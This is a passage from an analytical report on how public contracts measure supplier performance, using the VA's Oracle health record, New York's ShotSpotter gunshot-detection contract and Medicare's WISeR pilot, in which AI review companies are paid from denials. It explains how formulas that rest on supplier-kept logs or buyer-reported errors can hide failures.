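Cerner missed the target in five months between November 2020 and March 2022, and VA received a credit for each under the 2018 contract. *VA Signs New, Tougher Contract* (2023), a Military.com article, cites a 2022 FedScoop report that put the penalties at roughly $325,000, compared with the $4.4 billion the company had received. That is about seven cents for every $1,000 of revenue. If those five months account for the whole sum, each missed month cost Cerner about $65,000. A document from the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs also puts the credits at "a few hundred thousand dollars" over five years.

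The contract also made these credits VA's "sole and exclusive remedy" for missed availability. Indiana's contract used the same words but preserved the State's right to terminate. VA did not send a formal letter of concern until April 2022, nearly 18 months after the Spokane launch.

VA also relied on Oracle's data to work out what it was owed. The auditors found that VA did no continuous monitoring of its own, could not see all the data behind Oracle's dashboard, and had no formal procedure for checking the figures or the credits. VA agreed in 2024 to write such a procedure.

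One incident shows why the choice of log matters. On March 3, 2022, staff in Spokane reported that patients' charts contained other patients' notes and lab results. Cerner gave the report a low priority. The hospital's director eventually told staff to stop using the system and treat all electronic patient data as corrupt, and the disruption lasted 27 hours. Cerner took more than 21 hours to raise the priority according to VA's records, but about 40 minutes according to its own. The ticket measure sets a deadline of five hours for a critical fault and six business days for a minor one. The party that sets the priority and keeps the record of it can therefore determine whether a deadline was missed.

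### The 2023 renegotiation

The contract's first five years ended in May 2023, and VA had an option, the buyer's right to extend, for another five. A month earlier, VA had halted deployments to new hospitals, with one exception, to work on problems at the five sites already using the system. Instead of taking the five-year option, VA negotiated five one-year options. DelBene counted 22 service levels and six "service-level obligations" in the revised contract, covering faults, responsiveness and links to other health systems.

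VA said the new terms would have produced about 30 times as much in credits for past outages. Thirty times $325,000 is a little under $10 million, or about 0.2 percent of what the company had received. That is still a small sum, although the new measures add further credits. Rosendale and Representative Mike Bost, the chairman of the full House committee, called the yearly terms an encouraging first step. But The Spokesman-Review's *VA, Oracle Cerner agree on modified contract for troubled computer system* reports that they also said taxpayers needed "more than a wink and a nod".

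Oracle says it made outages its top priority when it bought Cerner and then turned to partial faults. It says it accepted the incident-free measure knowing that it might miss the threshold in the short run. In August 2023 it scored 91.93 percent against a threshold of 93 and issued a credit. Oracle blamed faults from a large system update, said it would have scored 95.44 percent without them, and attributed about half of its incidents to such changes. The auditors' findings support this explanation, since 18 of the 35 incidents they examined came from poor control of changes to the system. Changes can also cause faults in hosted AI models, which is why buyers want notice before a supplier replaces the model.

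VA also contributed to the trouble. Its officials told the subcommittee that the department had heavily customised the software and asked for functions that no commercial customer used. DelBene said that, overall, he was not confident in Oracle's performance.

The drop in outages is hard to attribute to the new contract. Oracle's run of outage-free months began around October 2022, about seven months before the renegotiation, and was broken only in April 2023. Halting deployments probably helped too, since fewer new sites meant fewer new faults. Partial failures are a better test because they carried no credit before 2023, but the record on them is mixed. Oracle reached 95 percent incident-free time in four of the ten months to September 2023, and the auditors counted 193 more major incidents between the signing and March 2024, one of which lasted more than 18 hours.

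Users were much less satisfied than one would expect from the availability figures. In a 2023 survey by the research firm KLAS, 26 percent of VA employees agreed that the system had been available when they needed it over the previous two weeks, and 58 percent said it had not. Only 10 percent said it enabled them to deliver high-quality care, compared with 56 percent for VistA, the old VA system. DelBene pointed out that the survey measured opinions and that people often dislike a system they have just had to learn, but he conceded that having nine out of ten users unhappy was a problem.

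### Deployments in 2026

VA switched on the record at a joint hospital with the Defense Department in North Chicago in March 2024, and resumed wider deployment in 2026. The second wave covered four medical centres in June (Olsen 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*), and three more followed in August (Hughes 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*). GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* puts the year's total at 13 sites by mid-November. Including earlier deployments, that makes about 19 sites in a health system with some 170 medical centres. VA plans to double the pace in 2027.

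GAO reports that as of August 2026 VA had not fully implemented 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations, which concern costs, scheduling, management, user satisfaction and testing. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (2026), Oliverio reports a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning supervisors about poor training and unresolved clinical problems. These are one person's claims, but they concern problems that the availability figure does not measure.

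VA has also raised the contract's ceiling from just under $10 billion to $26.9 billion and extended the deadline for placing orders from May 2028 to May 2036, according to HigherGov, a site that compiles federal contract records. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that VA now estimates the programme's cost at $56.5 billion, a figure that auditors cannot yet check.

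### What a one-year renewal is worth

A yearly renewal gives the buyer a fixed date on which to correct its measures, which is probably the most useful thing VA gained. DelBene said VA had set up the contract so that it could tighten the thresholds at each option, and was already considering which ones to change. A buyer that discovers an unknown queue in year one can write a measure for it in year two. Buyers of AI have even more reason to want yearly renewals, because they learn much of what a system does only by using it.

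The renewal date also lets the buyer threaten to leave, but the strength of that threat depends on the buyer's alternatives, and VA's are poor. Three earlier attempts to modernise its records failed over two decades. A main purpose of the project was to share one record with the Defense Department, which uses the same Oracle system and had 184,000 users on it by late 2023. VistA still runs at most VA hospitals, but a converted hospital would have to move its data and retrain its staff to go back to it.

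Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving Oracle would cost VA $100 million for each converted hospital. To avoid leaving, VA would pay a premium of up to $500 million with five hospitals converted and up to $1.9 billion with 19. Oracle can presumably make a similar estimate, so each hospital VA converts weakens VA's position at the next renewal, whether the term is one year or five.

VA has renewed the contract each time so far. In June 2024 it awarded an 11-month second option, and it said it had sought system improvements and more predictable costs in the negotiations. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that VA awarded a third option in May 2025. These renewals do not prove that VA lacked leverage, since a threat to leave can work without being carried out, but Oracle had little reason to expect VA to leave.

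VA had better leverage through its control over new deployments. Because it orders work under the contract in stages, it could withhold most of Oracle's future deployment business without shutting down the record system at any hospital. It did this for more than three years, and in that time Oracle largely stopped the outages. But VA had to keep running two systems, and its leverage shrinks as the rollout nears completion. Doubling the pace in 2027 will make it shrink faster.

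A buyer of AI could make this lever explicit by requiring the system to meet its service levels, and satisfy its users, at a few sites before the supplier gets more. The buyer could also keep its own logs and test cases, and run the old process for a while, so that it could leave the supplier more easily. In 2023 Rosendale asked DelBene about a bill that would have required each medical centre's director to certify the system as fit before VA installed it there. DelBene said local managers should support the rollout but committed VA only to its own launch criteria. The bill would have given the decision to people who work with the system every day and have less at stake in the programme's reputation.

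## Gunshot detection in New York: a target met and most alerts unconfirmed

VA's original service level counted outages but not lost orders. The New York City Police Department's contract for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police, has a similar gap. The supplier, SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until April 2023), must detect at least 90 percent of certain outdoor shootings, and it has usually scored above that. But when city auditors examined eight months of alerts, they found that officers had confirmed a shooting for only 8 to 20 percent of them. The company can still meet its target because the contract does not penalize it for false alerts, such as those set off by fireworks.

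### From sensor to alert

SoundThinking has more than 2,000 sensors above the streets of New York. According to the NYPD's policy on the system, *ShotSpotter* (2026), at least three sensors must pick up a sharp, sudden sound before the company reviews it. The system locates the sound by comparing when it reached each sensor (trilateration, in SoundThinking's *Disclaimer*). Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a sensor that picks up a shot half a second later than another sensor is about 170 metres farther from the gun.

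Software filters out sounds that are clearly not gunshots. Employees at the company's review centre listen to the rest, look at the waveform, and either publish an alert or dismiss the sound. They dismiss most of these sounds. The target is to finish within 60 seconds, and in June 2023 alerts reached the NYPD an average of 43 seconds after the sound. The alert then appears on officers' phones, and a dispatcher sends a patrol car.

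The City of Sacramento (2025), another ShotSpotter customer, describes the filtering software as artificial intelligence. NYPD's draft policy stated that ShotSpotter did not use artificial intelligence, but the department removed that sentence after public commenters pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of the term. The label makes little difference to the contract, because its performance target applies to the alerts that the software and reviewers produce together.

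### The 90 percent formula

NYPD first hired the company in August 2014 and had paid it $45.4 million by June 2023. The department renewed the contract in November 2021 for about $22 million, according to The City Record's *Gunshot Detection System* (2021), and added a service level. NYPD blacked out parts of the contract before giving it to a records requester, as the correspondence in MuckRock's *ShotSpotter Contract (New York City Police Department)* (2022) shows. The fullest public account of the service level is therefore the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, which the city's elected financial officer, Brad Lander, published in June 2024. It gives this formula:

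Score = published incidents ÷ (published incidents + missed incidents + false negatives)

Published incidents are all the alerts the company sends. Missed incidents are confirmed shootings that the system did not detect. False negatives are shootings that the system detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else.

The service level covers only outdoor gunfire inside a coverage area, from an unsilenced gun firing standard commercial ammunition larger than .25 calibre. A ShotSpotter contract from another city, excerpted in Law Insider's *Accurate Location definition*, also excludes shots from doorways, windows and vehicles. If New York's contract uses the same definition, a missed drive-by shooting would not count against the company. The company also promises to locate each shot within 25 metres, but the formula does not account for alerts that send officers to the wrong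 place.

The company supplies the number of alerts, and NYPD tells it about misses, which are shootings that a 911 caller or patrol officer reported but for which there was no alert. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company commissioned, describes how the company handles such reports from customers in general. It opens a ticket, investigates, and decides whether it made an error, the customer was mistaken, or the shot was of a kind the system is not meant to detect. The sensors keep only 24 hours of audio, so if a customer waits two days to report a miss, the company may have nothing to check.

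If a borough's score falls below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes a credit of two weeks' fees for that borough, so it may owe nothing for a single very bad month. In July 2022 four of the five boroughs scored below 90 percent, but only Manhattan produced a credit for that quarter, because it scored below 90 percent again in September.

### Recall and precision

A detector can fail by missing real events or by reporting events that did not happen. Recall is the share of real events it reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real. The table shows three invented systems. Each covers an area with 100 shootings, and the police report every miss.

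| System | True alerts | False alerts | Recall | Precision | Score under New York's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 92 | 5 | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| Noisy | 95 | 700 | 95% | 12% | 99% |
| Poor | 50 | 450 | 50% | 10% | 91% |

The careful and noisy systems both meet a 90 percent recall target, but officers following the noisy one would make about seven wasted trips for every real shooting. A recall target alone does not protect the buyer from false alerts.

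New York's formula also counts false alerts as successes, so it measures recall only if every alert is a real shooting. This is why the noisy system scores higher than the careful one, and why a system that misses half of all shootings still passes. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, and NYPD reported 30 shootings that had triggered no alert, so the score was 105 out of 135, or 78 percent. With the same 30 misses, another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 90 percent, even if all 165 had been set off by fireworks.

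The contract thus gives reviewers a reason to publish sounds they are unsure about, much as job training agencies had reason to favour clients who were easy to place. There is no public evidence that the company told reviewers to publish doubtful sounds, and doing so would risk annoying its customers. But the company loses no money when an officer finds nothing at the scene.

### Eight months of alerts

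The auditors used NYPD's own tracking data. They began with July 2022, the month with the lowest score, and September 2022, the most recent month available. Officers confirmed 20 percent of alerts in July and 17 percent in September. Because these shares were low, the auditors added January to June 2023, when the monthly share ranged from 8 to 13 percent. They chose the months by judgement rather than at random and acknowledged that their results could not be projected to other periods.

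NYPD counts an alert as confirmed if there is evidence such as a gun, shell casings, video, a victim, an eyewitness or a 911 call. These are the results for June 2023:

| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | — |
| Unconfirmed: not enough evidence either way | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded: something else, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |

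Officers spent about 427 hours on the unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, or 36 twelve-hour shifts, if one officer went to each. This figure is rough because the recorded closing time is not always when officers left. It is also only about 14 hours a day across some 90 square miles, or 28 if officers went in pairs. NYPD added that officers already on patrol answer the alerts, not officers on overtime. The effect on residents may matter more. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defender organisation that wants the city to drop ShotSpotter, calculated that Black residents live in precincts with almost twice the citywide average of unconfirmed alerts. The auditors found that the company had generally put its sensors where confirmed shootings were most common.

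Scores on what the contract does measure were mostly good. The main exception was Manhattan, which missed the target in 8 months of 2022. The company blamed noise and dense buildings, particularly in Harlem, and moved or replaced some sensors. The auditors wrote that all the other boroughs met the target that year. But the monthly figures SoundThinking (2024) attached to its reply show Staten Island below 90 percent in five months, and the company paid a credit for it.

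The company paid $90,756 in credits from April 2022 to June 2024. That is about $5.50 for every $1,000 in fees, although the most it could have lost was about $150. VA received about seven cents per $1,000 under its original terms.

July 2022 had the lowest score of the eight sampled months and also the highest share of confirmed alerts. In early 2023 every borough reached 90 percent, while the confirmed share fell to its lowest. This pattern would appear if reviewers began publishing more doubtful sounds, but also if there were fewer real shootings. BDS also found that the confirmed share had been fairly stable since 2015. In the tracking data it obtained through a records request, officers had confirmed 16.6 percent of the 75,266 alerts up to August 2024.

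### What an unconfirmed alert means

In a February 2025 press release, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller complained of false positives that send officers out to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". His auditors had not found that. They classed 5 percent of the June 2023 alerts as unfounded and 82 percent as unconfirmed, and some of the unconfirmed alerts were surely real shootings. Precision was somewhere between 13 percent, if none of the unconfirmed alerts were real, and 95 percent, if all of them were, and the data cannot narrow this range.

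NYPD argued that confirmed shootings are the wrong measure because patrol officers can't always find evidence of real gunfire. A revolver doesn't eject its casings, a gunman firing from a car may drive off with them, and most alerts come at night, when officers cannot easily get footage from private cameras. It added that in most cases officers file a complaint report and detectives follow up, so a shooting may be confirmed later. These are good reasons not to read 13 percent as the system's precision, but they don't justify having no measure of false alerts. NYPD does not record whether detectives later confirm an alert, so it has no evidence of how many they confirm.

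Some evidence suggests that false alerts are common. BDS found that alerts roughly triple around July 4 and rise even more around New Year's Eve in some years, while the confirmed share falls. People fire guns to celebrate, but a system that never mistook fireworks for gunfire should not show such a strong pattern. BDS also argues that low confirmation rates in other cities rule out poor police work as the cause. That argument is weaker, because casings and witnesses disappear in every city.

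The department's other main reason was speed. The auditors calculated that in June 2023 officers arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots. NYPD fairly objected that the comparison leaves out the time people take to call. That delay may be several minutes, while the company's own delay, also left out, averaged 43 seconds, so ShotSpotter probably saves more than the 98 seconds the auditors found. But the 90 percent formula leaves out speed too, so the contract does not measure earlier arrival, even if that is what the department mainly values.

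The audit's count of confirmed shootings with no 911 call comes closer to measuring what the department wants. In June 2023, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no call. Officers answered 940 alerts that month, about 28 for each of those 33 shootings. At fees of about $7.3 million a year, the city paid roughly $18,500 for each one. The real number of shootings that only ShotSpotter reported may be much higher, since a shooting without a caller is harder to confirm. Whether the system is worth this price depends on how many victims or gunmen officers found as a result, which the auditors did not report.

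NYPD also complained that the auditors had told it to write a better standard without proposing one. It could base one on two numbers, precision and recall. To estimate precision, it could draw a random sample of recordings each month and have acoustic experts whom the company does not pay judge them, alongside whatever officers and detectives found. SoundThinking's reply supports this idea. The company attached five recordings of unconfirmed alerts and argued that anyone could hear that they were gunfire. Because the company chose the five, they show that some unconfirmed alerts are real but not how many. A random sample would show how many, apart from sounds that even experts cannot classify. To estimate recall, the department could fire test rounds at known places and times and count the alerts.

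The contract could then set a minimum for each number. The minimum for precision is a policy choice, because a city might reasonably accept several wasted trips to reach one wounded person sooner. An agency that buys software to flag suspicious benefit claims faces the same choice. If it pays only for the share of fraud caught, the supplier can earn more by flagging almost every claim.

### The company's 97 percent

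SoundThinking defends the system's accuracy mainly by claiming that it is right 97 percent of the time. Edgeworth Analytics examined 672,496 alerts sent to all customers from 2019 to 2021 and put accuracy at 97.69 percent and false alerts at 0.36 percent. SoundThinking cited similar analyses up to 2022 as independent confirmation in its reply to a letter about its federal funding.

Edgeworth checked the company's arithmetic and records, but did not listen to recordings or visit scenes. It counted an alert as correct unless a customer reported an error and the company agreed. According to the auditors' data, police in New York classed 5 percent of the June 2023 alerts as unfounded, about 14 times Edgeworth's rate of false alerts. One month in one city is limited evidence, but it suggests that police departments do not report most of the false alerts they recognise, let alone the ones they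 are unsure about.

Customers vary in how often they report errors, so Edgeworth recalculated accuracy without the 10% of customers that reported least often. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The result also barely changed when Edgeworth assumed that those customers had reported as often as the customer at the tenth percentile. Because both tests compare customers only with each other, they would reveal a problem if a few customers were unusually lax, but not if nearly all customers report few errors.

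The company's explanation for unconfirmed alerts also undermines its accuracy figures. It cites a 2018 police report that 75 to 80 percent of shootings in New York go unreported to 911, which would explain why so many alerts have no caller to back them up. But NYPD learns of most misses from 911 calls. In 2022 the company sent 1,518 alerts in Manhattan and NYPD reported 213 misses, which makes a score of 88 percent. If those were only a fifth to a quarter of the real misses, there were between about 850 and 1,070, and the score would have been 59 to 64 percent even if every alert was real. (Patrol officers also report some misses, so this estimate is somewhat too harsh.)

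If residents instead report most shootings, the count of misses is about right, but most of the unconfirmed alerts are probably false and should not count as successes. If officers confirmed 17 to 20 percent of Manhattan's alerts, the citywide share in the two sampled months of that year, they confirmed about 260 to 300 shootings that ShotSpotter detected. With 213 misses, recall would be 55 to 59 percent. Both estimates are rough and concern the worst borough, but under opposite assumptions they both put the true recall well below the score.

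Estimates of how much gunfire goes unreported can also be circular. Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution figure of 88 percent, which comes from comparing ShotSpotter alerts with calls to the police. If an alert is false, there was no gunfire to report, so false alerts make the public look less likely to call. Sacramento reported that only about 11 percent of its 2024 alerts had an associated call from the public, and presented this as a sign of the system's value. The low figure could also be due to false alerts.

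Any AI contract that calculates accuracy from the errors the buyer reports has this weakness. Suppose a benefits assistant gives 10,000 answers in a month, 500 of them wrong, and the agency hears about 20. The reported accuracy is 99.8 percent, but the true figure is 95 percent. People often don't know they got a wrong answer, and busy staff have little reason to file reports. The score also improves if the agency stops checking. Under New York's formula, accuracy would be 100 percent if the NYPD stopped reporting misses. To avoid this, the buyer needs to check a random sample of outputs itself, and an outsider should rule on disputed errors because the supplier has money at stake in each one.

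### The renewal, and Chicago

The auditors advised the NYPD not to renew the contract, due to expire in December 2024, without a fuller evaluation. The department disagreed, arguing that there was no time for one and that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public. The auditors replied that almost six months remained.

NYPD then signed a three-year renewal, and on February 5, 2025 Lander declined to register it. City rules do not let the comptroller refuse a contract because the product is poor, and he said the audit had not influenced his decision. His staff objected that the agreement added an optional fourth year, at a higher fee of $85,097 per square mile, and that NYPD had signed it without the legal approvals that changed terms require. SoundThinking answered that NYPD had asked for the extra year and that the problem was easy to fix. It also said, correctly, that its contracts contain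 performance standards and penalties, but Lander had complained that there was no penalty for false alerts.

On February 18, 2025, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The company said it was still required to maintain 90 percent accuracy and had averaged 94 percent in 2024, but it mentioned no standard for false alerts. The NYPD was still using the system when it updated its policy in February 2026, and the renewal should run until December 2027.

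The city's rules make it harder to fix the measure. VA left itself room to tighten its thresholds at each yearly renewal, but in New York, according to the comptroller's office, a renewal that substantively alters the original terms breaks the procurement rules. That protects the city from suppliers seeking higher prices, but could also hinder a new limit on false alerts. NYPD added the 90 percent service level around the 2021 renewal, so the obstacle may be getting approval rather than an outright ban.

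Chicago gave up the system. Its contract began in August 2018 and ended on November 22, 2024, after eight modifications, according to the City of Chicago's *Modification Summary Report*. Critics there had relied on the same kind of evidence as New York's auditors. BDS cites a study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law organisation, which counted more than 40,000 deployments in 21 months that turned up no gun crime. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reports that residents voted overwhelmingly in November 2026 to bring gunshot detection back, while Mayor Brandon Johnson was preparing to test a possible replacement. *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reported on November 18 that aldermen had given the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. A new contract would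 let Chicago set a limit on false alerts before it comes to depend on the supplier.

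## Medicare's AI reviewers: payment from a share of savings

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It is due to run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS hired six technology companies, which use AI and clinicians to check whether selected treatments meet Medicare's rules. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they turn a request down. SoundThinking loses no money when it sends officers to a firework, but these companies can make money from a mistaken refusal if nobody gets it reversed.

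### Who may deny a treatment

CMS began with 13 mostly elective services that it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as implanted nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Each company covers one state. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. If the doctor doesn't ask first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

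Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. The guide requires the clinician to confirm that the request fails Medicare's coverage criteria. It does not specify how long the review should take or whether the clinician should reach a view before seeing the software's suggestion. Companies may also deny a request because of technical errors or insufficient documents. They can dismiss a request without considering medical need, for example if the patient's Medicare number is invalid.

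After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician at the company. The doctor can formally appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Before treating, the doctor must also warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment in order to appeal.

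### The fee for one denial

The guide gives this formula for a denied request:

Fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for a visit that included the treatment, excluding the patient's own share. The discount is the proportion of claims for the treatment that Medicare's ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway, an adjustment the job training programme did not make when it counted placements. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the company's score for accuracy and timeliness.

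If the benchmark is $4,000, the discount is 3 percent and the company has a good quality score, the fee is $4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $970.

| What happens | Company's fee | What the payment records show |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves a treatment that meets the rules | $0 | An approval |
| It denies a treatment that breaks the rules, and the doctor accepts this | $970 | A lasting denial |
| It wrongly denies a treatment, then approves it when the doctor resubmits within 120 days | $0 | A reversal |
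| It wrongly denies a treatment; the doctor provides it anyway and wins an appeal | $0, after CMS takes back anything already paid | A reversal |
| It wrongly denies a treatment, and the patient gives up | $970 | A lasting denial |

CMS cannot tell the second and last rows apart unless someone reopens the file. The company earns as much when a patient gives up as when it correctly stops a wasteful procedure.

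The 120-day limit creates another gap, because the guide treats any later request for the same treatment as new. If the doctor tries again on day 130 and the company approves, the first denial still appears to meet every condition for payment, so Medicare would pay for both the treatment and the $970 fee. If the company denies the new request, it could apparently earn a second fee. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that companies earn only one payment per beneficiary however often the doctor resubmits, but under the guide that is true only within the 120 days.

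The formula also gives companies no reward for teaching doctors what Medicare covers. If a company did this so well that nobody requested an uncovered treatment, it would save Medicare a lot of money and earn nothing. CMS requires companies to do some of this teaching and can penalize a company that neglects it.

### How much the quality score matters

CMS audits a sample of decisions against Medicare's criteria and counts the results, along with timeliness, toward a quality score. A score of 85 percent or more earns the company its full fee, a score of 60 to 84 percent reduces the fee by 5 percent, and any lower score, even zero, reduces it by 10 percent.

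Suppose a company correctly denies 200 requests in a quarter and earns $970 for each, or $194,000. If it also wrongly denies 25 patients who then give up, and its quality score drops to the lowest band as a result, it earns 225 × $970 × 0.9, or about $196,400. Even after the largest possible quality cut, it earns about $2,400 more than it would have without the wrong denials.

CMS does have stronger remedies. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists corrective action plans, withheld payments and termination, and counts inaccurate decisions, missing data and inadequate outreach to doctors as poor performance. The frequently asked questions add that a company with "a high rate of inaccuracy" may lose its place, without specifying the rate. That leaves the same uncertainty as Indiana's definition of material breach. Still, CMS is better placed to carry out the threat than VA was with Oracle,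 because 66 companies applied for the six places, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained the program's records.

CMS changed the payment terms before launch. In its 2025 request for applications, it planned to hold a fee for up to a year if the doctor resubmitted, and to adjust for quality annually. Under the current guide, CMS calculates fees and quality each quarter, starting 120 days after the quarter ends. CMS may also advance half of the expected fee earlier, before it knows the quality score or how many denials doctors will overturn, and settle the difference later. The guide's version history lists an amendment to the payment method in December 2025 and no change to it in the two versions since.

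### CMS's case for paying this way

Under traditional Medicare, doctors earn more when they provide more services, and for most procedures nobody checks in advance whether they are needed. CMS argues that unnecessary procedures waste money and can injure patients. A company paid from savings earns nothing unless spending falls, so the government does not have to pay for the technology before knowing whether it works. By contrast, Medicare reimburses its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews.

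CMS also argues that the fee discourages wrong denials, because the company bears the cost of every resubmission. Whether it does depends on how often doctors resubmit. Suppose approving a request by software costs nothing, each clinician review costs $100, and resubmitting after a wrong denial always succeeds. The company loses $200 on a wrong denial if the doctor resubmits and makes $870 if the doctor does not. It profits from wrong denials if more than about 19 percent of these doctors give up.

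Doctors have a financial reason to fight for an expensive operation, so the safeguard is probably strongest there. It is weaker for a cheap injection, where an hour of paperwork can cost the practice more than the injection would earn, although the company's fee is also smaller.

As evidence, CMS cites its earlier use of prior approval for some hospital outpatient services, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment. Medicare spent $51 million on these services in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023. The drop suggests that requiring approval cuts spending, but it does not show how much of the lost care was unnecessary. It also provides little evidence about paying reviewers from the savings, which is the new part of the design.

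### Appeals as a measure of accuracy

CMS plans to track how often doctors resubmit and appeal, and how those cases end. These figures are easy to collect and hard for the company to dispute, since each reversal is a denial that someone has already overturned. But they cover only the denials that people contest.

Suppose a company issues 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong, and doctors get half of the wrong ones reversed. The reversal rate is 10 percent, while the true error rate is 20 percent. If the company's portal then becomes so slow that doctors challenge only 20 of the 200 wrong denials, and win all 20, the reversal rate falls to 2 percent even though the company is no more accurate. New York's gunshot detection score has the same weakness, because it improves when police report fewer misses. A falling reversal rate could mean better decisions or more discouraged doctors, and CMS would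 need the number of resubmissions and appeals to tell which is more likely.

A random audit of uncontested denials would fill most of the gap. If independent clinicians rechecked 300 of them and found 60 wrong, CMS could estimate an error rate of 20 percent, give or take about 4.5 points. It could then take back 20 percent of the fees on all uncontested denials, plus a surcharge. Under the present formula, the same audit can cost the company at most 10 percent of its fees, unless CMS uses the stronger remedies. Auditing approvals would matter too, since reviewers who fear a surcharge may approve doubtful treatments.

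### The first year

CMS soon wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. EFF published the letters in October, and *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) summarises them and the replies.

| Company | CMS's complaint in early 2026 | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility; said most causes were fixed |
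| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and a late start; said it met deadlines by February 28 |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters; questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still closed after a month's extension | None in the released records |

Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until it was ready, according to records EFF (2026) released in September. The fee would lead one to expect the opposite, because Innovaccer earns nothing from automatic approvals.

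The same records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Innovaccer's approval rate looks much higher. In Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a set of slides from August, the company reported 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed about 22 percent and was waiting for medical records on about 15 percent. It also reported approving about 80 percent, which probably refers only to cases it had decided, since the shares add up to more than 100. That would mean roughly 5,700 denials.

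All six companies work under the same fee formula, so the fee alone cannot explain why Virtix denied most requests and Innovaccer approved most. The figures come from different months and states, and local coverage rules vary, but the gap is wide enough to justify having the same clinicians recheck a sample from both companies. No public figure appears to exist for how many denials doctors have overturned or for the total fees the companies have earned.

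CMS has acted most visibly on late decisions. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reports that by early September CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline. CMS had also raised Virtix's pattern of denials in March, but lateness is easier to prove than a wrong decision. Under the guide, doctors whose requests are almost always approved were to be exempted starting in July 2026, but the exemption will not reach Ohio until early 2027, according to Innovaccer's slides.

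### Observed and predicted harm

Delay is the best-documented harm. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. In March feedback on Innovaccer, medical staff described patients in pain, some of them crying, as they waited for spinal procedures. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) complained of errors and red tape.

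These accounts are not neutral, because hospitals and doctors lose income under the pilot and the senator who published the survey has criticized the pilot. But the accounts agree with CMS's own letters. The fee is an unlikely cause of the delays, because a company earns nothing from a request it has not answered and can lose quality points for lateness. The rushed launch, six months after CMS announced the pilot, is a better explanation.

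Critics predict that the fee will lead companies to deny care that patients need, but nobody has shown this yet. The released letters do not establish that patients lost necessary treatment, and one would expect a high denial rate if CMS picked services that doctors overuse. But CMS's main payment records could not reveal the harm even if it were happening, so the absence of such evidence there is only weak evidence of safety. The risk would grow if the pilot expanded. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained discusses adding more urgent services, including air ambulances and cancer treatment, for which even a three-day wait could be dangerous.

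### Congress and the courts

In May 2026, GAO decided that the notice launching the pilot was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect, because the notice affected the rights and obligations of doctors and patients (GAO, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). In June, Democrats asked CMS for more data on the pilot (Olsen, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it.

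The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in June that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and the pilot continues under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, 2026. EFF's lawsuit, filed in March, seeks records and does not challenge the pilot. The suit has produced much of the evidence about the first year, including the companies' agreements with CMS. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the latest release, of more than 800 pages, on October 27.

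## Acceptance testing of AI systems in federal purchases

Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the Medicare pilot began that its review software was unfinished. Buyers usually rely on an acceptance test to learn whether a system is ready. An agency that accepts a system gives up most of its rights to reject it, so a test that is too small can leave the agency with failures it had little chance of finding.

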